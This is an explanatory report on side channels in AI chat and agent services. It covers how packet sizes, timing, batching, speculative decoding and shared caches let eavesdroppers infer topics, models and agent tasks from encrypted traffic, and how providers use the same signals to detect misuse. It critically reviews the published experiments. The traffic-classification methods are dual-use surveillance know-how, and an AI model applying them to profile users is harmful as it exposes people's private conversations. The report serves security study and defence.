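# Output length, response time and compute use as signals of AI misuse and as leaks of private content

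## What length, timing and compute use reveal, and who can see them

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots and AI coding tools. Most people use them over the internet, sending a prompt to a data centre where a model writes an answer and sends it back. Encryption hides the text in transit, but not how long the answer was or how fast it came. The company running the model also knows how much computing the answer took. Facts like these, which are about a request but separate from its content, are called metadata. When metadata reveal something that a system's designers meant to keep hidden, security researchers call this a side channel.

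Providers, the companies that run the models, search output length, response time and compute use for signs of misuse, meaning customers or intruders using a model in ways its provider forbids. Security researchers study what an eavesdropper, someone who can see encrypted network packets but not decrypt them, could learn from the same signals. The signals work the same way in both cases.

### How a model answers

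A model reads and writes in tokens. A token is a word or part of one. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "tokenize", which a model may split into "token" and "ize". A space usually belongs to the word that follows it, and a full stop is normally a token of its own.

Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, divide the work of answering into two phases. During prefill the model processes the prompt, and since it can handle all the prompt's tokens in parallel, this takes little time. During decode it writes the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so the model cannot start on the tenth until it has the ninth. Every step takes about as long as the last, and the time for a whole answer therefore grows roughly in line with the number of tokens in it. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, a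 guide for developers who use OpenAI's models on Microsoft's Azure cloud, has this as a formula:

total time = time to first token + (average time between tokens × tokens generated)

If the first token takes half a second and each further token takes 20 milliseconds, a 50-token answer takes about 1.5 seconds and a 500-token answer about 10.5 seconds. Anyone who knows those two per-token times and measures an answer at 4.5 seconds can work out that it had about 200 tokens.

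In practice the estimate is rougher, because models differ in speed and a busy system is slower. Microsoft warns developers that a five-second response of 2,000 tokens is very different from a five-second response of 50. Some providers also use shortcuts that generate predictable tokens faster, so the pace varies with the text. This makes the token count harder to estimate, but it also leaks information about the text itself. Carlini and Nasr (2024) point out in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* that outsiders can measure such variations across a network, because a model often needs a fraction of a second for a single token. Many other timing attacks depend on far smaller differences inside a processor.

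Output length can reveal content because the two are often related. Models built mainly for English can need up to 13 times as many tokens for the same task in a language with little training data, so the token count is a clue to the language. Zhang and colleagues also found that when a model labels a text and explains its choice, the explanation tends to be longer for some labels than for others.

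### Streaming, hidden reasoning and the bill

Most chat services stream their answers, sending each piece while the model is still writing the rest. Streaming lets the user start reading sooner but does not shorten the total time. It also reveals much more to an observer on the network, who can count the tokens and time each one. When an answer arrives all at once, the observer can see only the total time and total size.

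Many current models also write tokens that the user never sees. These reasoning tokens come before the answer or between parts of it, and OpenAI says they number from a few hundred to tens of thousands, depending on the problem. The company hides their text, charges for them as output and reports the exact count with each response. Developers can set the reasoning effort on a scale from "none" to "max", though few models accept every level. At any one level, the model uses fewer tokens on simple tasks than on hard ones.

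Two answers of the same visible length can therefore cost the developer very different amounts. If two answers each have 200 visible tokens, but one used 400 reasoning tokens and the other 20,000, the developer pays for 600 output tokens for the first and 20,200 for the second. The difference roughly indicates how hard each question was for the model, but it also depends on the effort level the developer chose.

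Developers receive the token counts in a short usage record. Microsoft's published sample lists 33 tokens in the prompt, 557 in the answer and 590 in total, and includes none of the conversation's text. But over thousands of requests, such records show which accounts are busy, at what hours, and whether they send long documents or short questions.

### Why encryption hides words and not sizes

Traffic between a user and an AI service normally runs over TLS, the protocol behind the padlock in a web browser. TLS scrambles the text so that only the two ends can read it, but it hardly changes the amount of data. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, write the relation as

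size(ciphertext) = size(plaintext) + C

where the plaintext is the original data, the ciphertext is the encrypted version and C is a small constant. Some older ciphers round each message up to a whole number of blocks of, for example, 16 bytes, and this blurs the size of a short word. The ciphers now in common use, such as AES-GCM and ChaCha20, work at any length and add no such blur.

Encrypted records reveal the length of their content because of how the TLS protocol is designed, not because of a flaw in the cryptography. In the current TLS 1.3 standard (2026), the IETF, the internet standards body, defines the length of an encrypted record as the length of the content, plus any padding, plus one byte, plus whatever the encryption algorithm adds. Padding is meaningless data added to hide the real size. It is optional, and the applications that run on top of TLS decide when and how much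 to pad. The IETF acknowledges that TLS "does not provide any specific defenses against this form of attack", referring to the analysis of lengths and timings, and adds that strong defences would probably slow delivery and increase traffic. Weiss and colleagues examined the main AI assistants for their 2024 paper and found that most vendors sent each token as soon as the model produced it, without padding.

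Packet lengths can still reveal the length of each token. Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* includes recorded traffic from a model answering a question about Portugal, in which a packet of length 95 carried the four-letter token "Port" and a packet of length 93 carried the two-letter token "ug". The rest of each packet therefore had a length of 91. Suppose the same service streams the answer "I have an itchy rash", a sentence that Weiss and colleagues use to explain tokens, with one token per packet.

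| Token | Characters, counting the space before it | Packet size an outsider sees |
|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 92 |
| have | 5 | 96 |
| an | 3 | 94 |
| itchy | 6 | 97 |
| rash | 5 | 96 |

The outsider subtracts 91 from each packet's size to get the token lengths 1, 5, 3, 6 and 5. Some services send the whole answer so far with every new token. The packets would then measure 92, 97, 100, 106 and 111, and the differences between them give the same lengths.

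The sequence does not identify the sentence, since "I take my daily pill" fits it equally well. Weiss and colleagues count close to 800,000 grammatical ways to fill the two gaps in "She has a ___ and a ___" with a four-letter and a five-letter noun. An attacker has to narrow the possibilities using knowledge of how the assistant usually writes, and laboratory experiments have measured how well this works.

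Services can also send several tokens together (batching). The outsider then learns only the combined length of each group, as *NetEcho* (2025) sets out. If the first three tokens of the example travelled in one packet and the last two in another, the outsider would see packet sizes of 100 and 102, assuming the same wrapping, and would know that the answer had nine characters followed by eleven. Without streaming, the outsider would learn only the total of twenty.

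### Who sees what

How much of this anyone can use depends on where they stand.

| Observer | What it can see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Prompts, answers, hidden reasoning, exact token counts, timing, effort level, the account behind each request | Who is really behind an account; what a customer does with the answers |
| Developer of an app built on the model | Its own users' prompts and answers, token counts including reasoning, response times, cost | The text of the reasoning; other developers' traffic |
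| Cloud host | Response times and token counts if requests pass through its own gateway; otherwise machine load and network traffic | Content, if contract or technical design shuts it out |
| Eavesdropper | Size, timing and direction of encrypted packets, and which service they go to | Content; the exact number of reasoning tokens |
| Another customer on the same machines | How fast its own requests come back | Anything about its neighbours directly |

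The provider has the fullest view and can in principle read the conversations, but it still has reasons to look at metadata. Reading everything is expensive, and some misuse only becomes visible across many requests. For example, a rival that collects a model's answers to train its own model, a practice known as distillation, may send thousands of prompts that are each innocent. A provider may also have agreed not to keep a customer's text, which OpenAI offers as Zero Data Retention.

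Developers can see detailed records of their own traffic. OpenAI's *Reviewing API usage and costs* describes exports going back one year, broken down by project, user, model and API key (the secret code an application uses to identify itself). A developer can use these exports to notice that someone has stolen a key, but anyone who gets into the account can also use them to see which of the developer's users are active and when.

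What a cloud host can see depends on whether it runs the model or only rents out machines. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models behind its own gateway, and its monitoring tools record the time to the first token, the time to the last, and the number of tokens in and out. A firm that only rents machines to a provider sees less detailed information, such as which chips are busy and how much data comes and goes.

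An eavesdropper has to be on the network path between the user and the service. Microsoft's blog post on the *Whisper Leak* research gives as examples a state actor at an internet provider, someone on the same local network and someone connected to the same Wi-Fi router. Such an observer can detect hidden reasoning at most as pauses before or during the answer, and a long prompt or a busy server can also cause pauses.

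Unlike the other observers, another customer needs no access to anyone's traffic, only the ability to send requests and time the replies. This can work because providers save computing by storing the results of prompts they have already processed, so a new prompt that begins the same way, or means much the same, gets a faster answer. The customer may infer from a quick reply that someone else recently asked something similar. According to McDonald and Bar Or, the attack requires the attacker and victim to share the same part of the provider's system, which an outsider cannot always arrange.

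### One observer's gain, another's loss

A method that identifies requests of a certain kind from their size and timing works the same way whoever runs it. McDonald and Bar Or trained theirs to recognise questions about whether money laundering is legal, which a bank regulator might find useful to detect. By changing only the training examples, an oppressive government could use the same method to look for requests about protests, banned material, elections or journalism, which Microsoft lists among the topics such a government might target.

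The interests of these observers therefore conflict. Padding that defeats an eavesdropper also removes information that a cloud host or network operator could use to look for misuse without access to the text. Stored results that speed up one customer's answers give another customer something to probe. A host that learns to recognise forbidden work from machine load alone also learns something about what all its lawful customers are doing, including those who pay to keep their work hidden from the host.

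The conflict has limits, however. The provider counts tokens before it pads and encrypts the output, so it can hide the counts from eavesdroppers on the network and still use them to look for misuse. The trade-off applies to observers outside the provider, who see only what it lets through.

The two uses also require different kinds of accuracy. An eavesdropper looking for people who discuss a banned subject may be satisfied with finding one in twenty of them, as long as nearly everyone flagged did discuss it. A provider trying to stop dangerous misuse needs to catch a larger share, and may accept a fair number of false alarms if a person checks each one before the provider acts against the account.

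### How to measure accuracy

Suppose that a provider handles 10,000 requests, of which 100 are misuse, and that its detector raises 200 alerts, 80 of them correct.

The base rate is the share of all requests that are misuse, here 100 of 10,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 80 of 200, or 40%. Recall is the share of misuse requests that raise an alert, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent requests that raise an alert, here 120 of 9,900, or about 1.2%.

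All four figures describe the same detector on the same day, but a reader who saw only the false-positive rate would think it much better than a reader who saw only the precision. The false-positive rate looks small because the false alarms are divided by a very large number of innocent requests. Precision falls as misuse gets rarer, even if the detector does not change, because innocent requests make up more of what it flags.

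There is also a trade-off between precision and recall. Most detectors give each request a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which a score raises an alert. With a strict threshold, the detector above might raise only 50 alerts and be right in 45 of them, for a precision of 90% and a recall of 45%. With a very loose threshold, it might raise 1,900 alerts and be right in 95, for a precision of 5% and a recall of 95%.

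Researchers commonly use AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, to score a detector with a single number that does not depend on the threshold. They move the threshold from strict to loose, plot the precision at each level of recall, and measure the area under the curve. The result is roughly the detector's average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect detector scores 100%.

AUPRC is easy to misread because a detector that guesses at random scores about the base rate. In the provider's example, that would be about 1%. Almost half of the questions in McDonald and Bar Or's collection were targets, so random guessing would have scored about 50%, and a score of 90% there is less impressive than the same score where targets are rare. Their best result against GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers was 90.1%. They projected that in traffic with 10,000 other conversations for every one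 on the target topic, only 1.1% of that detector's alerts would be correct, even with a threshold so strict that it caught one target in twenty.

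## Laboratory experiments on reading encrypted conversations from packet sizes

In 2024 Weiss and colleagues trained a language model to choose among the many sentences that fit one sequence of token lengths. Most later experiments have tried to determine only whether the user asked about a certain subject, what kind of task it was, or which model or agent produced the traffic. These questions have short lists of possible answers, and researchers have answered them much more accurately than they have recovered the words.

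### Guessing the words

The 2024 attack resembles machine translation, with a list of token lengths as the input and an English sentence as the output. Many sentences can fit the same lengths, but ordinary grammar and usage make most of them unlikely. The previous sentence also helps, since an explanation of how to apply an itch cream may be followed by one of how often to use it. AI assistants also reuse stock phrases, such as "As an AI language model", especially at the start of an answer.

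An attacker can learn these habits by collecting an assistant's answers, either as a paying customer or from public datasets. Weiss and colleagues used a public collection of conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4. They took the first answer from each of about 570,000 general enquiries and set aside 10,000 for the test. They trained one model to guess the opening segment of an answer, usually about a sentence long, and a second to guess each later segment, using the previous guess as context.

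A program then scored how closely each guess matched the meaning of the real text, up to 1 for a perfect match. The researchers counted a score above 0.5 as a success. They chose this threshold after most of the 100 participants in a survey thought that guesses above roughly that level gave away the content or topic. By this measure, the attack revealed the topic of 53% of opening segments. For 27%, the score was above 0.9, which the researchers count as accurate reconstruction, and 13% matched the original letter for letter.

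The figures of 53% and 27% come from the final paper, which Weiss and colleagues presented at the USENIX Security conference in August 2024. An earlier draft, which still circulates, gave them as 55% and 29%.

Both figures apply only to opening segments, although the paper's summary presents them as shares of whole responses. Openings are easier to recover because they are more formulaic. Over whole answers, which averaged between 12 and 13 sentences, the attack revealed the topic in 38% of cases, came close to the original in 9% and matched it exactly in 1%.

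The threshold for success is also low. One real opening was "Alcohol consumption can have a harmful effect on liver function", and the guess had "sleep patterns" instead of "liver function". It scored 0.66 and counted as a success. Token lengths could not have distinguished the two phrases, because "liver" and "sleep" both have five letters, and "function" and "patterns" both have eight. An eavesdropper would have learned that the conversation was about alcohol and health but been wrong about the health problem, which may be the part the user most wanted to keep private.

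The attack depended heavily on examples of the assistant's own writing. When the researchers trained the same system on ordinary web text instead of GPT-4's answers, its success rate on opening segments fell from 53% to 5%. The success rate on topics outside the training collection was 28%. An attacker would therefore do best when targeting a well-known assistant and conversations on subjects that many people ask about.

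Weiss and colleagues also tried the attack on traffic from real services. It revealed the topic of 38% of openings from ChatGPT in a web browser and 41% from Microsoft's Copilot. The attacking models had never seen Copilot's answers, but Copilot also ran on GPT-4, which makes the result less surprising. The rate was 18% for OpenAI's developer interface, which sent tokens in pairs. Most of the vendors that the researchers contacted changed their systems within a month, so these figures describe the services as they were in early 2024. A later attack, *NetEcho*, is designed to recover both the user's prompts and the answers.

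Refusals may be another weak point. An assistant that turns down a request often names what it is refusing, for example "creating content that could be used for phishing". Weiss and colleagues had no refusals in their data, so they could not measure how easily an attacker could recognise them. But refusals are formulaic and usually open the answer, the conditions in which their attack worked best.

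### Recognising one question in many wordings

An eavesdropper can tell whether someone is asking about a certain subject without reading the words. McDonald and Bar Or tested this in 2025 with a single question, whether money laundering is legal. They used a language model to write 100 versions of it, from "Is it a no-no to launder money?" to questions about legal precedents. They sent each version 100 times to each of 28 commercial models, and mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, asked once each. They added stray spaces to make every prompt slightly different, so that stored results would not speed up the repeats.

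For each answer they recorded the size of every encrypted record and the time since the one before. Three kinds of classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, then tried to pick out the money-laundering conversations:

- LightGBM builds a long series of decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the trees before it.
- An LSTM is a neural network that works through a sequence step by step and carries forward a memory of what came earlier.
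- The third classifier adapts BERT, a language model that already knows English, so that it can process sizes and times as if they were words.

The researchers held back 20 of the 100 wordings for the test, so the classifiers had to recognise versions of the question that were not in the training data. They repeated this five times with different wordings held back and reported the median.

The best score for each model ranged from 71.2% AUPRC for Amazon's Nova Lite to 100.0% for Mistral Large, while guessing would score about 50%. McDonald and Bar Or write that 17 of the 28 models scored above 98%, but their table shows 13 at 98.0% or more and 17 above 97%. Of the other 11, five scored between 89% and 94%, three Google models scored between 81% and 84%, and two Amazon models and a small Microsoft model scored below 78%.

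Packet sizes carried most of the information for the models with the highest scores, and timing added little. Timing mattered more for other models. The table shows the best result from the three classifiers for each kind of data.

| Model and host | Sizes only | Timing only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large (Mistral) | 100.0% | 64.3% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini (OpenAI) | 98.6% | 76.7% | 98.6% |
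| GPT-4o mini (Microsoft) | 93.2% | 81.8% | 93.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (Anthropic) | 80.1% | 80.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 78.5% | 83.4% | 84.0% |
| Nova Lite (Amazon) | 70.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

With Claude 3 Haiku, packet sizes and timing were equally useful, and the two together did much better than either alone, so they must have carried partly different information. Timing worked better than sizes for only a few models, including those from Google, which batched about 18 to 56 tokens in each message. Batching does not explain all the differences. The attack still scored 99% on Alibaba's models, which sent between four and five tokens at a time, but 77.5% on Amazon's Nova Pro, which sent tokens one at a time.

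The score also depended on the host. It was 98.0% for GPT-4.1 mini on OpenAI's own service and 89.7% on Microsoft's, so a model's result on one service does not carry over to another.

McDonald and Bar Or think a determined attacker could do better than they did. They collected a larger set of 121,111 conversations for GPT-4o on Microsoft's servers, and all three classifiers improved with more training data. Changing the randomness of the model's word choices made no statistically significant difference.

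The experiment is good evidence that an eavesdropper can recognise a known question, but weaker evidence that an eavesdropper can recognise a topic. Most of the 100 wordings ask whether the same act is against the law, so the answers are likely to begin alike and cover the same points. The background questions are about subjects such as rainbows, job screening and coding bootcamps. To show that traffic reveals the topic, the experiment would also have needed background questions on other topics with similar answers, such as whether tax evasion or insider trading is legal. A classifier that had only learned to recognise short legal explanations would do well in this test but flag many innocent legal questions in practice.

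The paper describes dividing all the background questions between training and validation (the tuning of a classifier during training), but does not explain which background questions were used in the final test. If the classifiers had already seen those questions, their scores would be too high.

### Identifying the model and the kind of request

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, tried to identify several things from one dataset. They downloaded ten open models and ran 60 prompts 100 times on each, producing 60,000 conversations. The prompts included ten of each type: summarising a text, writing code, mathematics, logic puzzles, technical explanations and adversarial requests. The researchers turned the recorded traffic from each conversation into 168 measurements of packet sizes, timing and order, and trained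 a standard classifier on them.

The researchers' summary gives 97.7% accuracy for identifying the model, but their detailed results give 95.7%. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. For identifying the kind of prompt, the summary gives 76.7% and the detailed results give 67.4%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The researchers do not explain these differences. The detailed figures are safer to use because the paper describes how the researchers reached them.

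The 67.4% comes from responses alone. Pouryousef and colleagues left out the requests because different kinds of prompt had very different lengths. A request to summarise a text has to include the text, and the typical summarising prompt in their data was 1,388 bytes long, compared with at most 283 bytes for any other kind. The size and timing of the request alone gave 51.7% accuracy. A classifier that relied on prompt length would fail on requests to summarise short texts.

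The response-only test also used prompts the classifier had not seen before. The classifier most often confused code with mathematics, since both tend to produce long, step-by-step answers. With only ten prompts of each kind, it is hard to know how well the result would hold for ten different mathematics questions.

One of the six kinds of conversation, those with adversarial requests, bears directly on misuse. If the results follow the order in which the researchers list the kinds, the classifier found 71% of the adversarial conversations and was right about 66% of those it labelled adversarial. Since one conversation in six was adversarial, this implies a false-positive rate of about 7%.

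### Why bursts reveal more than total length

Measurements of bursts were the most useful for identifying the model. A burst is a run of data packets in one direction, uninterrupted by any packet travelling the other way. The researchers measured how many bytes each burst held, how long it lasted and how far apart the bursts were.

Total length leaves out all of this. If two services each deliver 10,000 bytes, one in 200 small pieces and the other in 40 larger ones, the totals are the same, but anyone who sees the pieces can tell the services apart. Total length also changes with the question. The same model may write 50 words in reply to one prompt and 1,000 to the next, so a total of 10,000 bytes could easily have come from any of the ten models. The way a service divides and delivers its answers varies much less from prompt to prompt.

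Pouryousef and colleagues also measured the difference in bits, the unit of information. Picking out one of ten equally likely models takes log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. They estimated how much of this an observer could get from burst sizes alone:

information gained = initial uncertainty − remaining uncertainty = 3.32 − 0.30 = 3.02 bits

The remaining 0.30 bits is very little, since even a choice between two equally likely models would be a full bit. The estimate treats the measurements as independent of one another for any one model, a simplification that can make the total too high. But a classifier that used only burst sizes identified the right model 86.9% of the time, compared with 23.1% for one that used only the total volume of the response.

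Part of the explanation is that the size of the smallest burst hardly changed between conversations with the same model. The ten models had eight different values between them, so this size alone could identify most of them. It probably comes from fixed messages in the software that serves the model, and an update could change it at any time.

The 3.02 bits are about which model is answering, and not about what the user asked. For the kind of prompt, the differences between measurements are smaller:

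| Measurement of the response | Accuracy for the model | Accuracy for the kind of prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Total volume | 23.1% | 37.1% |
| Data rate | 31.7% | 42.2% |
| Packet sizes | 23.4% | 49.1% |
| Timing between packets | 59.4% | 55.4% |
| Burst sizes | 86.9% | Not tested separately |
| Guessing | 10.0% | 16.7% |

Total volume was more than twice as good as guessing here, because summaries and logic puzzles tend to need answers of different lengths. But removing total volume from the full set of response measurements made almost no difference, since the packet sizes and timing already contained the same information.

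Knowing which model a user is talking to helps an eavesdropper mainly as a step towards learning other things, such as the kind of prompt. Pouryousef and colleagues trained a separate prompt classifier for each model, so an attacker who copied their method would have to know the model first.

### Identifying agents and their tasks

An agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, uses tools such as web search, and decides what to do next based on the results. Its traffic can show much larger patterns than those created by word lengths, such as a long pause while another company's service responds or a sudden large transfer when an image is ready.

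Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis*, built AgentPrint, a system that uses these features. They tested it on GPTs, customised versions of ChatGPT that users build for a particular purpose, such as searching the scientific literature or drawing diagrams. AgentPrint divides a recording into short periods and counts the packets and bytes sent in each direction in each period. It works without the lengths of individual tokens, which major providers had by then begun to hide with batching and padding.

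AgentPrint correctly identified an agent from a list of 50 in 86.7% of cases. Its average F1 score, which is high only when precision and recall are both high, was 0.866 out of 1. It was 94.1% accurate at recognising which of five kinds of activity an agent was engaged in.

A list of the agents someone uses can reveal more than any one conversation. Zhang and colleagues sorted occupations into 12 groups and tried to infer each person's group from such a list, counting a success when the right group was among the top three guesses. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The method succeeded for 73.9% of 3,306 simulated users in occupations where language models are useful, and for 58.9% of simulated users from all occupations.

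The researchers also report 69.1% for 49 real people, but they based this result on the participants' preferences among agents and added random errors to imitate mistakes in identifying the agents from traffic. They did not record the participants' traffic over weeks and work out their occupations from it.

Agents that browse the web expose another signal, the network addresses of the sites they visit, which encryption does not hide. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) studied agents that answer a question by visiting between 70 and 140 websites. The researchers used the addresses and times of the visits to recover over 73% of the functional and domain knowledge in the user's prompt, by a similarity measure they devised. Running the agent on the user's own computer gives no protection, because the agent still has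 to contact the websites.

Pouryousef and colleagues studied teams of two to five agents working together on ten types of task, including fixing software, analysing contracts, clinical reasoning and bargaining. In some runs the agents talked to each other directly, and in others a central planner passed on all their messages. The observer saw only the traffic between the agents and the language model. The researchers report a top accuracy of 90.7% for identifying the task type in their summary, but 85.3% and 86.0% for the two arrangements in their detailed results. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. The researchers also give two different figures for the number of runs, 2,838 and 3,970.

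Hiding the sizes would not have been enough to protect these teams. When the researchers removed every measurement of size and volume, they could still identify the task from the pattern of pauses and exchanges in 54.0% of runs without a planner and 58.7% of runs with one. An observer who could see only one agent's traffic was right in 66.5% of runs without a planner and 78.0% of runs with one.

### Candidate lists, clean recordings and single questions

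In almost all these experiments, the classifier chooses from a list of candidates that the attacker knows in advance, such as six kinds of prompt or ten models, and the right answer is always on the list. Real users ask about things that fit none of the categories. In October 2024 there were 755,297 GPTs, and AgentPrint's list had 50. Zhang and colleagues also tested the attack with some agents from outside the list, and the typical F1 stayed above 0.80, but a small number of unfamiliar agents is a much easier test than hundreds of thousands.

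Longer lists of candidates make mistakes more likely. In the benchmark by Pouryousef and colleagues, accuracy for identifying the model fell from 98.5% with five candidates to 92.2% with twenty. This modest decline suggests that model identification would still work with a realistic number of well-known models. Identifying topics is harder because there is no natural list of them.

Accuracy fell more when conditions changed between training and use. Adding instructions around each prompt, without changing what it asked for, cut the accuracy for identifying the model from 93.2% to 69.5%. For teams of agents, a classifier trained on one of two arrangements recognised tasks correctly 83% of the time in that arrangement and 52% of the time in the other. An attacker could train on both arrangements, but would first have to know that both were in use.

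The recordings were also cleaner than those an eavesdropper would normally get. Pouryousef and colleagues ran the models and agents themselves and assumed that the attacker could tell where each conversation began and ended. Their server sent each piece of text as soon as it was ready. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the user dealt with one agent at a time, and wrote prompts to make each agent use its main functions. If someone asks an email-writing agent a casual health question, it gives an ordinary text answer, and the traffic has little to distinguish it.

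On a real network, the first difficulty may be finding the right packets. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), which studies how companies can find AI agents that employees use without approval, points out that many AI services share delivery networks with unrelated websites. Other AI traffic passes through a relay whose name has no obvious link to AI. Most of the experiments on chat services started with the right packets already identified.

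Most of the chat experiments used single questions. Weiss and colleagues took only the first answer from each conversation, McDonald and Bar Or sent isolated questions, and Pouryousef and colleagues opened a new session each time. McDonald and Bar Or expect longer conversations to reveal more, because the observer has more data about the same user. That is plausible when someone stays on one subject, but people also change the subject, ask for corrections and paste in documents, and none of the three experiments tested how this affects accuracy.

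### Telling malicious agents from ordinary ones

Agents that carry out cyberattacks give a more direct test of whether traffic can reveal misuse. In *ANT*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 3,114 runs of AI agents on 20 tasks. Seventeen were ordinary tasks, such as answering questions and weighing scientific evidence. The other three were cybersecurity misuse, including writing attack code and breaking into a deliberately insecure practice website. The researchers then tried 13 existing traffic-analysis methods on the recordings.

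All 13 methods classified more than 90% of the test runs correctly. But only 20 of the 209 runs were malicious, so a detector that never raised an alert would also have been right in 90.4% of them. One method did no better than that and caught three of the 20 malicious runs. Seven methods missed more than half of the malicious runs.

The methods that performed worst were mostly the five that examined each network connection separately and then combined the results. None of these five caught more than six of the 20 malicious runs. An agent opens many connections during a task, and most of them look ordinary on their own. Some methods that examined the whole run did far better. The best made four mistakes in 209 runs, and another, Deep Fingerprinting, caught 17 of the 20 malicious runs with two false alarms.

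Li and colleagues also tested how well the methods could identify which of five scenarios a run belonged to, and the best method was right 72.7% of the time. Scenarios with similar traffic were hard to separate, and malicious runs were hard to find when they followed the same steps as legitimate work.

Even the good results come from a narrow test. It had 20 malicious runs, so catching or missing one changes the recall by five percentage points. The training and test runs also came from the same 20 tasks, so the training data included examples of every kind of attack in the test.

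## Experiments on response times, decoding shortcuts and shared caches

The time a model takes to answer can reveal information that packet sizes do not. Someone watching the network can exploit the total time or the pace at which the text arrives. Stored results also make some replies faster, and an attacker can exploit this with only a customer account and a good guess at what another customer wrote.

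### Total time, languages and labels

Zhang and colleagues designed the attack in *Time Will Tell* to work even when a service sends the whole answer at once. The eavesdropper records the sizes of the encrypted request and answer, and estimates the number of tokens from the time between the request and the answer.

To work out the language of a translation, the attack uses two ratios:

token density = bytes in the answer ÷ tokens in the answer

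output-input ratio = bytes in the answer ÷ bytes in the request

Suppose two answers are both 240 bytes long, but one took 60 tokens and the other 120. Their token densities are 4 and 2 bytes per token, and the second took about twice as long to arrive. An attacker who has used the same service as an ordinary customer knows the usual densities of different languages.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on three translation models, with the user in Ohio and the server in Oregon. The attack identified the right language 83.2% of the time for Tower, 81.3% for MBart50 and 75.8% for M2M100. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Using exact token counts instead of timing gave almost the same results, so timing lost little information. The attack always identified Chinese and Russian, but it often confused related languages, and its success rate for Portuguese on MBart50 was only 34%.

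These results needed 50 translations by the same user into the same language. With a single translation and exact token counts, the success rate for Tower was 48%.

In the second experiment, a model sorted texts into two classes and explained each choice, and the attack predicted the class from the length of the explanation. Developers often include worked examples in the prompt, and the lengths of these examples affected the attack's accuracy. With Google's open model Gemma 2 and examples of equal length, predictions from exact token counts were correct 63% to 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy rose to about 79% when the example lengths exaggerated the model's own tendency to write longer explanations for one class, and averaged 55% when they countered it.

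Zhang and colleagues also attacked GPT-4o over the internet, again with examples that exaggerated the difference, and were right 74.7% of the time. The correlation between response time and token count was 0.370 for GPT-4o, compared with at least 0.987 on the researchers' own machines, so token counts explained only about 14% of the variation in GPT-4o's response times. Changes in server load were probably the main reason for the weaker correlation, since the time per token could more than double. The attack worked best when the attacker measured the service's speed at about the time of the attack. A cloud host that knows how busy its machines are should be able to estimate token counts more accurately than an outsider.

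Precision for a class would be lower if that class were rare. Suppose that a medical service assigns a label to one patient in ten, and that the attack is right for 75% of patients with the label and 75% of those without it. Only a quarter of the patients it identified as having the label would have it.

The attacker has to know what task the service performs, and in the tests on open models the server handled one request at a time. None of the models tested wrote hidden reasoning. With many current models, the total response time covers both the reasoning and the visible answer, so it is a poorer guide to the answer's length. It might still reveal how hard the request was, but these experiments did not test that.

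### Why predictable text arrives faster

Many services use a shortcut called speculative decoding. A small, fast model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them in a single step, which takes much less time than writing them one by one. The large model keeps the draft up to the first token that fails the check and replaces that token with its own.

Suppose a small model drafts four tokens in 10 milliseconds and a larger model checks them in 40. If all four pass, the user gets four tokens in 50 milliseconds. If the first one fails, the user gets one token in the same time. The small model is more often right about predictable text, such as a list of numbers in order, so the pace of an answer shows which parts were predictable.

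In *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference*, Carlini and Nasr looked for signs of such shortcuts in three versions of GPT-4. They compared easy requests, such as counting from 1 to 100, with harder ones, such as writing a program to check for prime numbers. The version from June 2023 was equally fast on both. A later preview version was 10% faster on the easy requests than on the harder ones, and the version from April 2024 was twice as fast. Carlini and Nasr could not tell which shortcut OpenAI was using, but an eavesdropper would not need to know this to exploit the timing differences.

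In their simplest attack, the researchers tried to tell whether a user had asked for the first 50 numbers or 50 random ones. They were right 94.7% of the time for GPT-3.5, the least vulnerable of the OpenAI models they tested. For Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, they were right only 60% of the time at first, because the server sometimes put several tokens into one packet. They then used packet sizes to estimate how many tokens each packet held, and their success rate rose to 100%.

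Carlini and Nasr also tried to tell requests for medical advice from requests for coding help. On open models, they succeeded between 89.5% and 99.8% of the time after a conversation of several turns. On the ChatGPT website, they used both timing and packet sizes and reached 79% accuracy with GPT-4 and 82% with GPT-4o from a single answer. They could also pick the user's language from a list of ten about half the time. But medical advice and code differ in much more than their subject. Code is full of fixed patterns that a small model can predict, so the result is only weak evidence that timing could separate two medical topics.

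The attack can also stop working when a provider changes its system. Carlini and Nasr trained it on one day and repeated it over a month. It stayed effective against Claude, slowly became less effective against GPT-4, and suddenly became no better than guessing against GPT-3.5, probably because OpenAI had changed how it ran the model.

Providers have since replaced all these models, but McDonald and Bar Or's timing results from 2025 show that the problem persisted. *NetEcho* also reports that a broad set of applications still leaked a lot of information through their traffic, despite defences.

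### A formal test for telling two conversations apart

*Wiretapping LLMs* (Soleimani, Jia and colleagues, 2025) applies indistinguishability, a common test of encryption schemes, to conversations with language models. In the standard test, the attacker chooses two messages, the system encrypts one of them at random, and the attacker guesses which one. The scheme is secure if no practical attacker can do noticeably better than chance. In the paper's version, the attacker guesses from the size and timing of the encrypted packets.

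A common score for such a game, when both messages are equally likely, is the attacker's advantage:

advantage = 2 × share of correct guesses − 1

Carlini and Nasr's attack on GPT-3.5 had an advantage of 0.894, and their first attempt on Claude had an advantage of 0.2, where 0 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is a perfect attack.

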